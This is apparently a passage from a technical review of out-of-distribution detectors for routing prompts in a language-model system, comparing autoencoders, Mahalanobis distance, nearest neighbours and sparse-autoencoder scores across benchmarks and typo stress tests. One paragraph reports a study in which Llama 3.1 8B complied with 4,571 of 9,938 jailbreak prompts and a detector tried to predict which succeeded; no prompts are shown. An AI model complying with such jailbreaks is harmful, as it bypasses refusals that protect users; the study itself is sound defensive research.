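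Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the massive entries in Qwen3-4B, MoLEM's language model, consistently sit on the first token and hardly change with the input. The prompt-end feature therefore avoids them unless the prompt is a single token long, but an average over all tokens includes them. If the first token has an entry of 2,000 and the other tokens' entries in that position are near zero, the average is about 40 for a prompt of 50 tokens and 10 for one of 200. The reconstruction error would then depend partly on prompt length, and the autoencoder might reject a familiar problem because its prompt is short.

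The last layer has large entries of another kind. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, ran 50,000 Wikipedia fragments through eight language models. In the last layer of each model, between 4 and 38 of the several thousand dimensions were extreme for at least half of the fragments. In most of the models, these dimensions help to predict common next words such as "the". The largest entries of a prompt-end feature from the last layer may therefore reflect which word is likely to come next, and only indirectly the subject of the prompt.

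If 38 of 5,120 dimensions are ten times as large as the others, and the autoencoder has the same relative error in every dimension, those 38 account for 43% of the total squared error. Language models are known to have such large entries, but none of these studies trained an autoencoder, so the effect on a detector is inferred from arithmetic. Yu and colleagues' low error rates suggest that large entries need not ruin a detector, at least when the domains are far apart.

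The obvious remedy is to divide each dimension by its standard deviation on familiar data before training, but this gives a dimension that hardly varies the same weight as all the others, so a tiny, harmless change in it can produce a large error. Nguyen, Hoang and Huynh (2026), in *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection*, instead squash large feature values with a sigmoid function so that they can't dominate training. They reached an AUROC of 0.990 on photographs of industrial products. For hidden states, squashing might also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, since an unusually large entry can be what makes an input unfamiliar.

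### What normalization limits

Most current language models rescale the hidden state after the last layer. A common method is RMSNorm, which Shi and colleagues write as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2 + \epsilon}} \odot w$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\odot w$ multiplies each dimension by its own learned weight. Before this multiplication, nearly every vector has length $\sqrt{d}$. With weights of 1, both (1.5, 1.5) and (100, 100) become (1, 1).

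Runaway extrapolation can't occur in a detector that uses normalized hidden states, because no vector can be arbitrarily far from the others. Normalization should also largely remove Zhou's problem with short vectors. Neither benefit applies if the detector uses hidden states from before normalization.

Normalization fixes a vector's length but not its direction. Suppose that normalized familiar vectors lie on a short arc of a circle. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs every vector in the circle's plane also reconstructs the whole circle, including unfamiliar vectors on the opposite side. Normalization also leaves gaps between clusters of directions. The learned weights in its final scaling step can make some dimensions large again, and Macocco and colleagues link the extreme dimensions of the last layer partly to high weights in this step.

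Another reason not to apply the image results directly to language models is that someone attacking an image detector can choose every pixel, while a user of a language model chooses only tokens, from which the model computes the hidden state. Many vectors with a low error may correspond to no prompt. The proof about linear autoencoders shows that the detector would accept certain vectors, but does not establish whether any real prompt produces them.

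### Why rare but familiar inputs have large errors

False rejections come from the same training objective. It minimises the *average* error, so an unusual kind of input is weighted only in proportion to its frequency.

Suppose that 1% of familiar math prompts contain a table, and that these prompts vary by 5 units in a direction that no other prompt uses, while all prompts vary by 0.6 units in a second direction. Leaving out the first direction adds 0.01 × 5² = 0.25 to the average squared error, and leaving out the second adds 0.6² = 0.36. If the bottleneck has room for only one of them, keeping the second gives a lower average error. Every prompt with a table then has an error of at least 25, and the detector may reject all of them even though the training data included such prompts.

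Rarity doesn't always have this effect. In Bouman and Heskes' experiment with the digits 0 and 1, one area of low error contained few training images but corresponded to a 1 drawn on a steep diagonal. The autoencoder had extrapolated from common examples to a rare legitimate one, as its users would want. The same kind of extrapolation caused the false acceptance in the experiment with 4, 5 and 7, and reconstruction error alone can't distinguish the two cases.

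A wider bottleneck would give the autoencoder the capacity to represent prompts with tables, but it would also enlarge the surface that the autoencoder copies well, so more OOD inputs could pass. Adding training prompts of the rare kind would help without this drawback, if the designer knows which kinds are missing. A simple way to find out is to compare the errors of groups of validation prompts, such as those with and without tables.

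## Benchmark comparisons with other detectors on text

A linear autoencoder trained on points between (1, 1) and (2, 2) reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point would flag that point, and it needs neither a bottleneck nor any training. Good routing results such as MoLEM's therefore don't show that reconstruction error was necessary. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare several detectors on the same vectors.

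### Ten detectors on the same vectors

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compares detectors on twelve text datasets. Each dataset pairs familiar texts with OOD ones, such as ordinary text messages with spam, positive film reviews with negative ones, or psychology abstracts with abstracts from other fields. The detectors trained only on the familiar texts. Xiao and Fan converted each text into 33 embeddings, vectors meant to summarise the text. Most came from versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral (open language models with seven or eight billion weights) fine-tuned to produce embeddings. The rest came from three OpenAI embedding models and the older BERT and GloVe.

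The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve datasets, in per cent, for seven of the ten detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | Average over all embeddings | Best embedding for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Local outlier factor | How sparse a vector's surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the third-closest training vector | 77.7 | 90.7 |
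| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| Principal component analysis | Reconstruction error of a linear copy | 71.7 | 85.9 |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a centre in a learned space | 70.1 | 85.0 |
| Isolation forest | How few random splits isolate the vector | 68.0 | 80.5 |

Xiao and Fan conclude that deep detectors have no advantage over older ones on language model embeddings, and that nearest neighbours do best on average. Both conclusions are based on the last column, which reports each detector's score with the embedding that worked best for it on the test data. Choosing that embedding requires labelled OOD texts. The autoencoder ranks first when scores are averaged over all embeddings, which requires no such choice.

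Nearest neighbours and the autoencoder seem to be about equally good on text embeddings in general, because each one's lead comes mainly from one dataset. With the best embeddings, nearest neighbours lead almost entirely because of the IMDB film reviews, where they reach 73.4% and the autoencoder 59.2%. In the average over all embeddings, the autoencoder leads, but well over half of its lead comes from the Enron emails (87.5% against 78.9%).

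Principal component analysis amounts to a linear autoencoder. The nonlinear autoencoder scored 7 points higher on average and 22 points higher on the Enron emails, but the two may have had bottlenecks of different widths, so nonlinearity might not explain the whole difference.

MoLEM trains each autoencoder on only 3,000 prompts, while most of these datasets have at least 10,000 training texts. Xiao and Fan also ran a test with 1,000 training texts per dataset, and the autoencoder again beat nearest neighbours, by 81.1% to 79.2% on Mistral embeddings and by 79.0% to 76.8% on LLaMA-3 embeddings. A small training set therefore does not seem to be a reason to avoid the autoencoder.

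The same test included two chat models of similar size, which were given 100 familiar texts and then rated how unusual new ones were. They averaged 55.9% and 54.6%. But on short film reviews, where the OOD texts are the negative ones, they scored 82.1% and 80.9%, while no embedding-based detector exceeded 56%. The chat models could evidently detect a change of sentiment that barely showed in the embeddings. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so their averages are weak evidence of how a current model would score.

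At this scale, memory and compute give little reason to choose between the autoencoder and direct comparison with stored training vectors. MoLEM's 3,000 training vectors for one domain contain about 7.7 million numbers, while its autoencoder has 2.8 million weights. Comparing a new prompt with all 3,000 vectors takes little time relative to running the language model. With millions of training prompts, the autoencoder's fixed size would matter more.

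### What an AUROC implies at the 95th percentile

Xiao and Fan report no error rates at a fixed threshold, but the AUROC limits what those rates can be. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $\beta$ the false-acceptance rate at a threshold that rejects exactly 5% of familiar inputs. The false-acceptance rate averages $1-A$ over all false-rejection rates from 0 to 100%, and it cannot increase as the false-rejection rate rises.

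To make $\beta$ as small as possible, suppose that the detector accepts every OOD input until it rejects 5% of familiar ones, and a constant share $\beta$ from there on. Then $0.05 + 0.95\beta = 1-A$. To make $\beta$ as large as possible, suppose that it accepts a share $\beta$ up to that point and nothing afterwards, so that $0.05\beta = 1-A$. Together, these cases give

$$\frac{0.95-A}{0.95} \;\le\; \beta \;\le\; \frac{1-A}{0.05}$$

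The autoencoder's average AUROC of 78.9% implies an average false-acceptance rate of at least 17%. For nearest neighbours, the minimum is 18%. On the IMDB reviews, the autoencoder's average AUROC of 53.9% implies that it accepts at least 43% of the negative reviews.

The true false-acceptance rates could be far higher, because AUROC only puts an upper limit below 100% on them when it exceeds 95%. A detector with an AUROC of 98% could still accept 40% of OOD inputs. On one set of encyclopedia entries, the autoencoder reached an AUROC of 99.75% with LLaMA-3 embeddings, which guarantees a false-acceptance rate of at most 5%.

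### A less favourable result from an earlier benchmark

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLP-ADBench*, tested an autoencoder on eight datasets and got worse results. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, its AUROC averaged 0.748, compared with 0.820 for the local outlier factor and 0.863 for LUNAR, a small neural network that learns from the distances to a vector's neighbours. The autoencoder scored below both on every dataset. Given these averages, a 95th-percentile threshold would accept at least 21% of OOD texts with the autoencoder and at least 9% with LUNAR.

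The two benchmarks agree more closely on the OpenAI embedding they share than in their overall rankings. With that embedding, the autoencoder averaged 81.6% on ten of Xiao and Fan's datasets, behind the local outlier factor at 83.9% and nearest neighbours at 85.5%. The autoencoder's good overall average comes from other embeddings, mainly those of the open language models. These are closer to the hidden states that MoLEM uses, but they come from models fine-tuned for embedding, whereas MoLEM uses an unmodified model.

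Li and colleagues also left every detector at its default settings. This is fair, but it probably hurts an autoencoder more than a nearest-neighbour detector, since an autoencoder's performance depends on its width, depth and training time.

The autoencoder has a higher area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) than both the local outlier factor and LUNAR on two of the eight datasets. AUPRC summarises the fraction of flagged texts that are OOD as the detector catches a growing share of OOD texts. On the Emotion dataset, where fearful messages count as OOD, the autoencoder's AUPRC was 0.836 and LUNAR's was 0.311.

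The autoencoder's AUPRC of 0.836 can't be right if its AUROC of 0.707 on the same data is correct. The test set has about 105,000 familiar texts and 11,800 OOD ones, so an AUROC of 0.707 allows an AUPRC of at most about 0.73. That maximum occurs when 71% of the OOD texts rank above every familiar text and the rest rank below them all. On the Yelp reviews, the other dataset where the autoencoder beats those two detectors, the AUPRC and AUROC figures for some other detectors are inconsistent in the same way. The AUPRC results on these two datasets are therefore weak evidence for the autoencoder.

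### The last token or the average

The choice of summary vector can matter much more than the choice between an autoencoder and nearest neighbours. With one version of LLaMA-3, the autoencoder's AUROC for spam was 92.6% on the last token's vector and 67.7% on the average over all tokens. With another version, on encyclopedia entries, the average did better, at 90.4% compared with 72.3% for the last token.

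Xiao and Fan recommend the last token, which had a clear advantage in most cases when they averaged over all ten detectors. But for the autoencoder alone, across ten of the datasets and nine model versions, the last token scored higher in 44 of 90 comparisons, the average over tokens scored higher in 45, and one was a tie. The last token is ahead by 1.6 points on average, but only because of large gains on spam and the psychology abstracts.

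Whether the last token or the average works better depends on the kind of text and on how the model was trained. The last token did better in eight of nine comparisons on spam, while the average did better in all nine on IMDB reviews and eight of nine on the shorter film reviews. For model versions fine-tuned on labelled examples, the average did better in 21 of 30 comparisons.

This neither supports nor refutes MoLEM's choice of the last token. A designer could train one autoencoder on each summary and compare them on a few kinds of OOD prompt, but the ranking might reverse on other kinds.

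### Mahalanobis distance and larger models

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) compared two detectors that need only familiar data. Like MoLEM, both use the hidden states of unmodified models, but here the states are averaged over all tokens. The first detector is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all training vectors. The second is their own method, ReSCOPED, which uses a network of about eight million weights trained to remove noise from familiar vectors.

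The denoising network gives an estimate of $s(z)$, the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the familiar data's density rises at a vector $z$. ReSCOPED computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}(\nabla s(z))}$$

where the denominator measures how sharply the density curves. It flags vectors whose value of $T$ is unusual among familiar ones. For a standard bell curve in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z \rVert^2 / d$. Most vectors from such a distribution have a squared length close to $d$ and hence a $T$ close to 1. A vector at the exact centre has $T = 0$, so ReSCOPED can flag it, although its Mahalanobis distance is zero.

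Barkley and colleagues used two language benchmarks. In CLINC150, the familiar inputs are requests with one of 150 intents, such as booking a flight, and the OOD inputs are requests that match none of those intents. In SST, the familiar inputs are film reviews and the OOD inputs come from other text datasets. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
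|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The text results only partly support Barkley and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis distance perform almost equally on Qwen3-4B. On SST, however, the gap closes because ReSCOPED catches up, and the Mahalanobis distance works best on BERT, the oldest model in the table. On CLINC150, the two were already close on the smallest Qwen3 model. The broader study covers 59 combinations of model and task, 51 of which involve images.

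Barkley and colleagues didn't test reconstruction error, so their results are indirect evidence about autoencoders, though those results do set a standard to beat. The Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix, and it matched a trained network on Qwen3-4B, the model in MoLEM. Given its AUROC on CLINC150, a 95th-percentile threshold would accept at least 5% of OOD requests. On SST, an AUROC of 0.951 is consistent with accepting anywhere from 0 to 98% of OOD inputs, so the benchmark doesn't show how the detector would behave at that threshold.

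Barkley and colleagues also computed scores partway through a prompt. After each token, they averaged the hidden states so far and compared the resulting ReSCOPED score with the 99th percentile of scores for complete familiar requests. Each score takes about 5.4 milliseconds to compute for Qwen3-4B, and a system can act on it before the model starts writing an answer.

In their example of an OOD request, the score stayed above the threshold for most of the text. In their familiar example, the score fell below the threshold only as more words arrived, so a system that acted on the first few tokens could have wrongly rejected the request. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of complete requests doesn't control the false-rejection rate for fragments, which are a different kind of input. Setting a separate threshold for each length would correct this, but checking after every token would still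 give each request more chances to be wrongly rejected.

### Choosing a layer with the help of OOD examples

MoLEM takes its vectors from the last layer, whereas *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects a layer by testing each one. SCOPE is a gate for services that should answer only certain kinds of request. It trains a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer. The probe is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries that separates familiar from OOD examples. SCOPE keeps the layer whose probe has the highest AUROC on further OOD examples, then uses a conformal threshold to limit false rejections to about 5%.

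This procedure needs OOD examples both to train the probes and to choose the layer, whereas a plain autoencoder needs none. The final test uses held-out OOD inputs, mostly from other sources.

In a comparison on LLaMA2-7B, the probe did much better than standard detectors on the last layer. With travel requests as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance had to reject 75% of them to catch 95% of OOD requests, while the probe rejected none. On fine-grained banking requests, the figures were 83% and 18%. (SCOPE's FPR@95 counts false rejections, so it is not comparable with figures in the usual convention.)

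The probe uses a different layer from the Mahalanobis detector and was also trained on OOD examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. A cruder gate had the same two advantages but measured only the position along a single direction. It still had to reject 66% of travel requests, not much better than the Mahalanobis distance. These results leave open whether an autoencoder would benefit from an earlier layer.

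### Six boundaries at a fixed threshold

Li and colleagues also kept the chosen layer fixed and replaced the probe with other scores, including the reconstruction error of principal component analysis (PCA). PCA is the closest method in SCOPE to an autoencoder. It learns only from familiar data, though it benefits from a layer chosen with OOD examples. The table gives each detector's error rate at the conformal threshold.

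| Familiar data and test inputs | Error counted | Linear reconstruction | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews; sentences from a translation dataset | False acceptance | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from a reasoning test | False acceptance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Travel requests; banking requests | False acceptance | 11% | 8% | 33% | 6% |
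| 38 banking intents; 39 other banking intents | False acceptance | 88% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Banking requests; the same intents in other words | False rejection | 89% | 100% | 73% | 13% |
| Film reviews; more film reviews | False rejection | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

On the newsgroup posts, linear reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.81, yet at the threshold it accepted every sentence pair, presumably because some familiar posts have very large errors. The probe caught 40% of the sentence pairs, but its results varied widely across the five random splits.

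The banking intents are the hardest case. Linear reconstruction accepted 88% of unfamiliar intents, only slightly better than the 95% that flagging 5% of inputs at random would accept. The probe was no better than chance, even though it had been trained on OOD banking requests.

Qwen2.5-14B reworded 500 banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. A bank would want to answer these requests, so rejecting them is a mistake. Linear reconstruction rejected 89% of them but only 12% of requests with unfamiliar intents, so its reconstruction error evidently reflected wording more than meaning.

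A single model wrote all the rewrites, so the detectors may have reacted to its style, and real customers' phrasing might cause fewer false rejections. Adding rewrites to the training and validation data would be a sensible precaution. The linear probe falsely rejected fewer rewrites, perhaps because its OOD training examples for this test were newsgroup posts, so it learned to detect a change of subject. It also failed to detect unfamiliar banking intents, so its tolerance of new wording isn't evidence that it distinguishes requests by meaning.

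### Evidence over a stream of requests

A gate that misses most unfamiliar requests can still show that something has changed if it flags more requests than it should. SCOPE turns this into a running test. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each request by

$$\frac{p_1}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if the gate rejects}, \qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-\varepsilon} \ \text{ if it accepts}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the expected false-rejection rate, just over 5%, and $p_1$ is a higher rate to test against, by default 30%. A rejection therefore multiplies the value by about 6, and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. SCOPE raises an alarm when the value reaches 100. Three rejections in a row are enough to trigger it, since 6³ = 216.

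If the gate rejects familiar requests at the rate $\varepsilon$, the expected factor is 1, so the value does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the stream, which avoids the usual buildup of false alarms from repeated checks. The value tends to grow once the gate rejects more than about 15% of requests. At a rate of 18%, an alarm takes about 64 requests on average.

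The results fit this calculation. On the unfamiliar banking intents, the Mahalanobis distance rejected 18% of requests and raised an alarm in 76% of streams, while linear reconstruction rejected 12% and raised an alarm in 41%. Linear reconstruction had rejected none of the sentence pairs, so there was no evidence to accumulate. On the reworded requests it raised an alarm in every stream, which would lead a bank to conclude wrongly, and with near certainty, that its customers were asking for something outside the service.

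The 1% limit assumes that the true false-rejection rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$. A conformal threshold ensures this only on average, and in SCOPE's tests false rejections ranged from 1.1% to 8.6%. At a true rate of 8%, the expected factor is 1.16, and the limit no longer holds. A more cautious designer could replace $\varepsilon$ with a value that the true rate is very unlikely to exceed, but alarms would then be slower.

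### Transitions between sparse features

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use a different kind of autoencoder, the sparse autoencoder, and ignore its reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder has an inner layer much wider than its input, but only a few of that layer's units are active for any input. Researchers can often attach a meaning to each unit, such as "terms related to acquisitions". Shaheen and Mendelson apply ready-made sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 units to the layers of Gemma 2, an open language model from Google.

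For each text, they average every unit's activity over the tokens, discard units that are active in almost any text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer. From familiar texts alone, they count how often unit $i$ in one layer occurs together with unit $j$ in the next. With $n_{ij}$ for this count and $n_i$ for its sum over all $j$, the estimated probability of the transition is

$$P(i \to j) = \frac{n_{ij} + \alpha}{n_i + \alpha D}$$

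where $D$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. A text's score is the average of $-\log P(i \to j)$ over its active pairs, so rare combinations raise it.

The table shows the share of familiar texts each detector rejects when it is set to catch 95% of OOD texts. The comparison method, a likelihood ratio, checks whether a new text has a higher probability under a copy of the model fine-tuned on familiar texts than under the original model.

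| Familiar texts | OOD texts | Transitions, 2B model | Transitions, 9B model | Likelihood ratio, 2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 11% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 20% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews (IMDB) | 62% | 34% | 0.7% |
| One category of news | Other categories (average of four splits) | 36% | 47% | 73% |
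| Five kinds of voice-assistant request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 15% | 32% | 15% |
| 150 intents (CLINC150) | Requests outside them | 83% | 48% | 56% |

The likelihood ratio is far better at recognising clearly different texts, but the transitions do better on news categories. On CLINC150, the smaller model would have to reject 83% of valid requests. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the intents being finer than the concepts the sparse units represent, so many intents activate the same units. The larger model did better on CLINC150 but worse on news and SNIPS, which is evidence against a general benefit from scale.

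Two of their side results are relevant to choosing the autoencoder's input vector. Averages over all tokens gave a more stable signal than the last token. Familiar texts also shared the most features in the middle layers, while features in late layers were more specific to individual texts. This is a reason to try an autoencoder on a middle layer, although the shared features may not be the ones that distinguish a domain. Another experiment used a different transition model and replaced the sparse units with the 32 largest entries of the raw hidden state. The AUROC on news was 0.753, compared with 0.912 for the same transition model on sparse units. Raw hidden states may still suit ordinary autoencoders, which use every entry and its size.

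Some of the false acceptances come from the way the benchmark defines OOD. When Shaheen and Mendelson trained on business news and treated technology news as OOD, the articles that passed most easily were reports of technology companies' earnings, such as "Intel Posts Higher Profit". In the reverse test, business articles about new messaging software and wireless networks passed as technology news. The benchmark counts these as errors because each article has only one label, but a service for business news would probably want to accept the Intel article.

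## Stress tests with corrupted, drifting and hostile inputs

Business news and technology news differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so a benchmark that pairs them can't show which difference a detector reacts to. A stress test alters familiar inputs in one known way, by a known amount, and measures how the detector's score changes.

### Typos in a model that has never seen one

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, built a test from TinyStories, a set of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. They trained an eight-layer language model with 25 million weights on these stories from scratch. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how a word splits into tokens. They then chose a share of the words and put one typo in each by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to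 it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. None of these changes altered the length of the text.

Suresh and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the model's hidden states. In layer 6, the number of different active features (units of the sparse autoencoder's inner layer) rose almost linearly as typos were added, and was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than with clean text.

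Their detector uses an energy score that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for rarely active features:

$$F(h) = \frac{\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The left-hand term is the squared error divided by $s$, the median error on the training data. In the right-hand term, $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which it is active. A feature that is active on 1% of training examples adds 4.6 for each unit of strength, since $\log 99 \approx 4.6$. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, and one that is active 90% of the time subtracts 2.2 per unit. A text therefore scores high if the sparse autoencoder reconstructs it badly or uses rare features to do so. The text's score is the average over its tokens.

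The mean score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean stories from corrupted ones, with two other scores for comparison. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its predictions.

| Words with a typo | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
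| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both rates, and its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was larger on the harder task. At 20% typos the two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so combining them might work better than using either alone.

### What the reconstruction error contributes

Suresh and colleagues report results only for the sum, so it is unclear how well reconstruction error would do alone. They say the error rises with typos and unfamiliar writing styles, but give no AUROC for the error alone.

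The relative weight of the two terms depends on how $s$ is defined. If $s$ is the median error of a whole vector, the reconstruction term is about 1 for a typical token, and the feature term supplies nearly all of the average score of 528. That would be hard to reconcile with Suresh and colleagues' statement that the two terms are on a similar scale. If $s$ is instead an average per dimension, while the numerator is a sum over all 512 dimensions, the reconstruction term is about 512 and the feature term contributes little. But under this definition, the reconstruction term for Llama 3.1 8B would be about 4,096, and that model's average score on clean stories was only 772. The definition could be right only if the sparse autoencoder reconstructed those stories far better than its own training data.

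The first reading seems more likely, in which case the typo experiments are mostly evidence about rare features. An ordinary autoencoder with a narrow bottleneck has no such features to count. Typos could affect its error less, or not at all if the change they cause lies in a direction that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

### Two ways to set the threshold

Suresh and colleagues tried thresholds at different numbers of standard deviations above the mean score of clean texts. The table shows the results for layer 6 with typos in 80% of the words, next to the false-rejection rate expected if clean scores followed a bell curve.

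| Threshold | Clean texts rejected | Bell curve | Corrupted texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 1 SD | 14.8% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Mean + 1.5 SD | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Mean + 2.5 SD | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Mean + 3 SD | 0.2% | 0.1% | 11.4% |

The scores closely follow a bell curve, probably because each one is an average over many tokens, and averages tend towards that shape. A standard-deviation rule therefore works well here. The error of a single prompt-end feature is not averaged over tokens, so the same rule could miss its target by more.

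A 95th-percentile threshold would lie between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the mean and catch practically every corrupted text. But this is a very easy case because four words in five are misspelled. At 20% typos, the AUROC of 0.815 implies that a 95th-percentile threshold accepts at least 14% of the corrupted texts. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the threshold accepts about 65%. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the change, which a designer doesn't know in advance.

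Their other method is a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around the familiar examples. They applied it to jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Of 9,938 such prompts, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 4,571 and refused the rest. Using only the number of extra active features, the SVM correctly classified 67.8% of the prompts as successful or unsuccessful. Always guessing "unsuccessful" would have been right 54% of the time. All the prompts were attacks, so the SVM's accuracy here doesn't show how well it would separate attacks from ordinary requests.

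### From the small model to Llama

In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean score rose about 11%, from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words, but the two groups' scores overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's much larger and more varied training data, which must have included many typos.

The sparse autoencoder may also be part of the reason. The Llama experiments used an existing one that the company Goodfire had trained on real conversations between people and chatbots. People misspell words in such conversations but rarely write like TinyStories, so clean stories may have been somewhat unlike its training data, and typos fairly common in it.

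Writing style affected the score as much as misspelling did. In the small model, the mean score was 558.0 for modern poetry, 600.4 for Shakespeare, and 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words. A correctly spelled speech from a play can therefore score higher than a badly misspelled story, and it is impossible to tell from the total score alone whether style or misspelling raised it.

The choice of layer hardly mattered for detecting heavy typos. When Suresh and colleagues classified the same texts using different layers of the small model, the layers agreed almost perfectly. But two detectors that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree, so this is weak evidence that the choice of layer would hardly matter for subtler changes.

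### When the meaning survives

A detector can correctly flag a misspelled question as unusual, but whether the system should refuse to answer it is a separate matter. Suresh and colleagues measured how typos affect accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have seen in training. With typos in 75% of the words, Llama's accuracy on MMLU-CF dropped from 53.7% to 46.3% (86% of its original accuracy), and GPT-4o mini's dropped from 65.3% to 59.5% (91%). A system that refused all these questions would avoid a modest rise in wrong answers but lose all the correct ones.

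Accuracy fell much more steeply on the original MMLU. Llama dropped from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in only 5% of the words, about twice the loss that fifteen times as many typos caused on MMLU-CF. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, since a typo could stop the model from recognising a question it had seen before, but some other difference between the clean and corrupted runs could also have contributed. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from 2025, dropped from 91.3% to 86.5% at the same typo rate, although most of its reasoning suggested that it had noticed the typos.

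The size of a spelling change is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Swapping the first two letters of "unclear" produces "nuclear", a real word that may look familiar to a detector, while swapping two letters in "because" produces a misspelling that any reader can correct. The score responds to form, so it may rise even when the intent is the same, as with the reworded banking requests that linear reconstruction mostly rejected.

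Instead of refusing a corrupted input, a system can try to correct for the errors. Suresh and colleagues trained a small add-on for Llama that moves the sparse features of error-ridden speech transcripts towards those of the clean text. With it, Llama answered 58.3% of questions about the transcripts exactly right, up from 49.5%. However, its score on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so much of the gain probably came from training on this kind of question and not from correcting for the noise.

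Flagged inputs can also serve as training data. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on misspelled stories and found that training on the tenth with the highest energy scores gave a final loss about 3% lower than training on the tenth with the lowest. The difference was 1.6% when they chose stories by Mahalanobis distance and almost zero when they chose by entropy. The model evidently has more to learn from the inputs that the energy score ranks as most unusual.

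### Corrupted images and the choice of layer

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) also use sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but on images. They train one on each of several layers of an image classifier and then discard the decoders, so the score does not use reconstruction error. The detector compares the sparse code of a new image with the average code of the class that the classifier predicts. The score is their cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point in the same direction), averaged over the layers.

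With a vision transformer as the classifier, AUROC averaged 92.4% over eight sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, the best of seven other methods. FPR@95 averaged 26.4% but ranged from 3.5% on handwritten digits to 83.8% on SSB-Hard, whose images are close to the familiar ones.

The choice of layer mattered more here than in the typo experiment. In the last layer, photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage largely overlapped with clean ones, while layers 4 and 7 separated them more clearly. For some other sets, including artistic renderings of familiar objects, the last layer worked best. If language models behave the same way, a detector on the last layer, such as MoLEM's, might miss surface damage that an earlier layer would reveal. That could be an advantage when the damage is harmless. Like Zhou's detector, the detector tested here needs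 a classifier trained on labelled data.

### A model that reads its own output

Inputs can also drift away from the familiar data without anyone corrupting them. A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it reads its own earlier output. Small mistakes in that output can lead it into hidden states that never occurred in training.

Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2019), in *State-Reification Networks*, compared an autoencoder's reconstruction error when a language model read its own output with the error when it read real text. The model was a recurrent network, a type that transformers have since replaced, with a single layer of 1,000 units, and it predicted Wikipedia text character by character. Between its hidden states and its output they placed a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore vectors after random noise has altered them.

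| Characters generated | Average error, relative to real text |
|---|---|
| 50 | 103% |
| 180 | 112% |
| 300 | 134% |

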